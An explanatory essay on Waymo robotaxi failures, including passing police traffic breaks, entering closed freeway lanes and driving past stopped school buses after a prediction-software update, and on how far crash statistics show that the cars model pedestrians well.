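Waymo's other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and it came days after California had barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. One of the incidents behind the ban happened during a "traffic break" and involved only vehicles. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, usually so that a crew can clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan recalls being confused by his first one but slowing down anyway, because an officer swerving with the lights on clearly did not want to be overtaken. The Waymo car tried to overtake and, according to Rivers, drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

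The patrol car signalled through its movement as much as its lights. A predictor can forecast the weaving accurately without recognising its purpose, as with the traffic officer who stands still. Its forecasts may even favour overtaking, because when the patrol car swings left, the right-hand side of the road is free for the next few seconds, and a planner that weighs only progress and collision risk has a reason to use that space. It is unknown whether this happened in the Waymo car, which may equally have detected the patrol car's lights and given them too little weight.

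Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November the company updated the software to reduce the problem, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Nobody was hurt. For a similar recall that June, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault, but the wording leaves open how much each contributed.

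### Predicting what a school bus wants

One recall does name the prediction software. In the United States, drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo's driverless cars had a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, a software release of 20 August 2025 changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way. All 3,067 cars covered by the recall had the fault. Police issued 12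 citations for it between 25 September and 14 November, and there were no collisions.

This is an unusual failure to model an interaction, because the software did account for how the car's position affected another road user but got the effect wrong. Children were about to cross, so the bus driver was in no hurry to leave.

A change to the predictor exposed the fault, but Waymo described the repair as a change in the car's priorities, so that it no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. The filing does not establish whether the predictor still misjudges what these buses are about to do. Stopped school buses are so rare that average displacement error would give little warning of such mistakes.

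Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint in which a Waymo car drives on after a student has crossed in front of it, while the student is still in the road. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's update had worked, and most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

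### The safety record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported that November. The available figures for pedestrian crashes are older. In December 2025, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, cited "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" in a statement that Good Morning America quoted. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the reduction as 92 per cent, which is equivalent, since one twelfth is about 8 per cent.

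If avoiding pedestrians required reading their gestures and glances, a fleet that was poor at it should not have a record like this. The statistics are therefore good evidence that a car can be safe around pedestrians without a complete model of how they negotiate, but much weaker evidence that Waymo's cars have such a model.

One reason is that the cars are compared with human drivers, many of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo itself attributes its results to fewer crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error". A car that always watches the road and brakes promptly would crash less often than the average driver even with a mediocre predictor.

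A car can also avoid crashes through caution, without predicting pedestrians well. Take the 100 invented encounters from earlier, in which 43 pedestrians would step out in front of a car that kept going. A car that predicted every pedestrian perfectly would brake for those 43 and drive past the other 57. If it could not predict any of them but braked early for everyone, it would also stop needlessly for the 57. Neither car would hit anybody, so their crash counts would be the same. They would differ in delay, in how much they frustrated the drivers behind, and perhaps in how pedestrians behaved towards them a year later.

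When a pedestrian is hidden from view, a driverless car can only protect them by driving cautiously. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, during drop-off time. Waymo reported minor injuries. A predictor that works from recent positions has no positions to use for a child behind an SUV, however well it models interaction. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car was careful enough for a street with young children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars.

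### Encounters without a crash

Crash statistics leave out most of what bears on communication between road users. There is nothing to report if a pedestrian steps out because she knows that the car will stop, as the game of chicken predicts, and the car does stop. There is also no crash to record if the car and the pedestrian each wait ten seconds for the other to go.

Crash reports sometimes happen to describe such an encounter. In one that Waymo filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a car leaving a San Francisco parking garage in July 2024 stopped for a cyclist. The cyclist passed in front of it, slowed, seemed to start getting off, reached out and touched the stationary car, backed up a little, dropped the bicycle and fell. Waymo recorded this as an alleged collision. The report gives the order of events in detail, but it is unclear why the cyclist touched the car. The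 cyclist may have lost balance, been gesturing to the car, or had some other reason.

Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society describes images of stalled robotaxis, some blocking one another. Waymo said in a blog post that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before they go. Drivers at a four-way stop often settle the order by edging forward or waving, so a car that requests a check is passing part of that negotiation to remote staff. This works for one car at a time, but if many cars request checks at once, the requests can arrive faster than staff can answer them, and the cars have to wait.

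A stalled car does not prove that its predictor is poor, because a car can forecast everyone's movements correctly and still stop if its planner is set to keep a wide margin. Waymo's researchers have published predictors such as MotionLM, but companies do not generally publish the ones that run in their cars, so outsiders cannot check a given stop against the forecast that preceded it. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing logs of each encounter at a kerb, including the predicted probability that the pedestrian would cross, what the car then did, whether she crossed, and how long both waited. Frequent stops would point to the planner if the car had correctly predicted that the pedestrian would wait, and to the predictor if it had wrongly predicted that she would cross.
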